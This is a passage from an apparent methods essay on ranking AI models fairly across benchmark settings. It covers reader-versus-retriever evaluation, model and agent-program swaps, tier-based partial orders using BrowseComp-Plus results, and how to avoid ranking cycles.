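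A developer who already has a search system and only needs a reader should compare models by giving each one the same passages in the same order. The evaluator can ask each question twice, once with the evidence among realistic wrong passages to measure accuracy with evidence (E), and once with only the wrong passages to measure accuracy without it (N). Another developer can combine E and N with the share of questions for which their own retriever finds the evidence (r).

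The invented readers X and Y from the discussion of retrievers swap ranks when r passes about 0.71. A developer whose retriever finds the evidence for 60% of questions should choose Y, and one whose retriever finds it for 85% should choose X. Publishing E and N would help both developers choose, while a single score at one value of r would mislead one of them.

The source of fixed evidence can favour one model. Passages found by one competitor's searches may suit the way that model approaches the questions. Passages from an independent retriever or from human annotators avoid this. Testing with fixed evidence also doesn't measure search ability, which accounted for most of GPT-4.1's lead over Qwen3-32B on BrowseComp-Plus.

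When the evaluator wants to know why one system beats another, swapping the parts is more informative than testing the finished products again. Suppose two companies each sell a model with its own agent program:

| Model | Company A's program | Company B's program |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 80% | 70% |
| Company B's model | 66% | 78% |

As sold, A's product scores 80% and B's scores 78%. With A's program, A's model leads B's by 14 points, but with B's program it trails by 8. A customer choosing a finished product should treat the two products as close. A developer committed to B's program has a clear reason to choose B's model. Batzner and colleagues examined results on CORE-Bench Hard in which switching agent programs helped one Anthropic model and hurt another. These results suggest that interactions between model and program matter in practice.

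### Tiers and partial orders

An evaluator can also leave two models unordered when their order depends on the setting. Let L(A, B) be the share of the stated settings in which A beats B by at least some minimum margin. The evaluator places A above B if

L(A, B) ≥ t

where t is 1 if A must lead in every setting, and lower if it only has to lead in most of them. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open.

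The ten agents that Chen and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus divide neatly under this rule. With a margin of 2 points and a requirement to lead with both retrievers, they form five tiers:

| Tier | Agents | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| 2 | o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| 3 | gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4 | 14.3–19.0% | 28.7–36.8% |
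| 5 | Search-R1-32B, Qwen3-32B | 3.5–3.9% | 10.4% |

The smallest gap between neighbouring tiers is 6.1 points, about 2.6 standard errors even without a paired test. A numbered list based on BM25 alone would put Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth and Sonnet 4 eighth. The tiers keep the well-supported part of the ranking and omit the part that the other retriever reverses. They are based on only two retrievers, and adding a third might merge some of them.

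Not every set of results divides into tiers. In this invented example, F beats H in both settings, but G is first in one setting and last in the other:

| Model | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 70 | 70 | 1–2 |
| G | 74 | 58 | 1–3 |
| H | 62 | 64 | 2–3 |

Putting F, G and H in one tier would hide F's consistent lead over H, but putting F and H in separate tiers would leave no correct place for G. Giving each model a range of ranks avoids both problems. Neuhof and Benjamini compute similar ranges by counting the models that are significantly better or worse than each model. The ranges here instead count the models that this rule places above and below it. They cover every position, while the champion set identifies only the models that can come first.

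Requiring a model to lead in most settings, instead of all of them, lets an evaluator order more pairs of models, but the results can contradict each other. Suppose three settings rank three models in the orders F-G-H, G-H-F and H-F-G. F beats G in two settings, G beats H in two, and H beats F in two, so these results form a cycle and give no overall ranking. To rule out cycles among m models, the evaluator can require a lead in more than (m − 1)/m of the settings. Each comparison in a cycle would then fail in fewer than 1/m of the settings. A cycle contains at most m comparisons, so they would all hold in at least one setting. This is impossible, because a single setting's ranking cannot contain a cycle. For Parupudi's twelve models and 26 settings, a model would have to lead in at least 24 settings.

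The ranking also depends on how large a lead must be to count. In the first table of this section, no model leads another under all three prompts, so a rule that requires this leaves all three unordered. If a lead of any size under two prompts is enough, C ranks first, followed by A and B. C ranks first even though it has the lowest average, because it beats A by 1 and 2 points under two prompts and loses by 12 under the other. With a minimum margin of 2 points, C no longer ranks above A.

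Suppose one model ranks above another on ARC-AGI-3 only if it scores higher both on the standard harness and with an adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra then ranks above Gemini 4 Argon. Neither Astra nor Fable 5.2 can rank above the other, because Fable leads on the standard harness and Astra scores 100% with an adapter, which Fable can't beat.

If a model must lead another in every setting to rank above it, adding settings can remove an ordering between two models but never create one. An evaluator who keeps adding settings may end up with every model in a single tier, and one who picks them after seeing the results can protect a favourite. Evaluators therefore need to fix the settings, margin and threshold before the test and publish them with the other details of the setup. Publishing the full table of scores as well lets readers who will use only one setting ignore the tiers and compare the scores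 for that setting. Readers without a particular setting in mind are better off choosing within a tier by price or speed than by a rank that depends on the evaluator's prompt.
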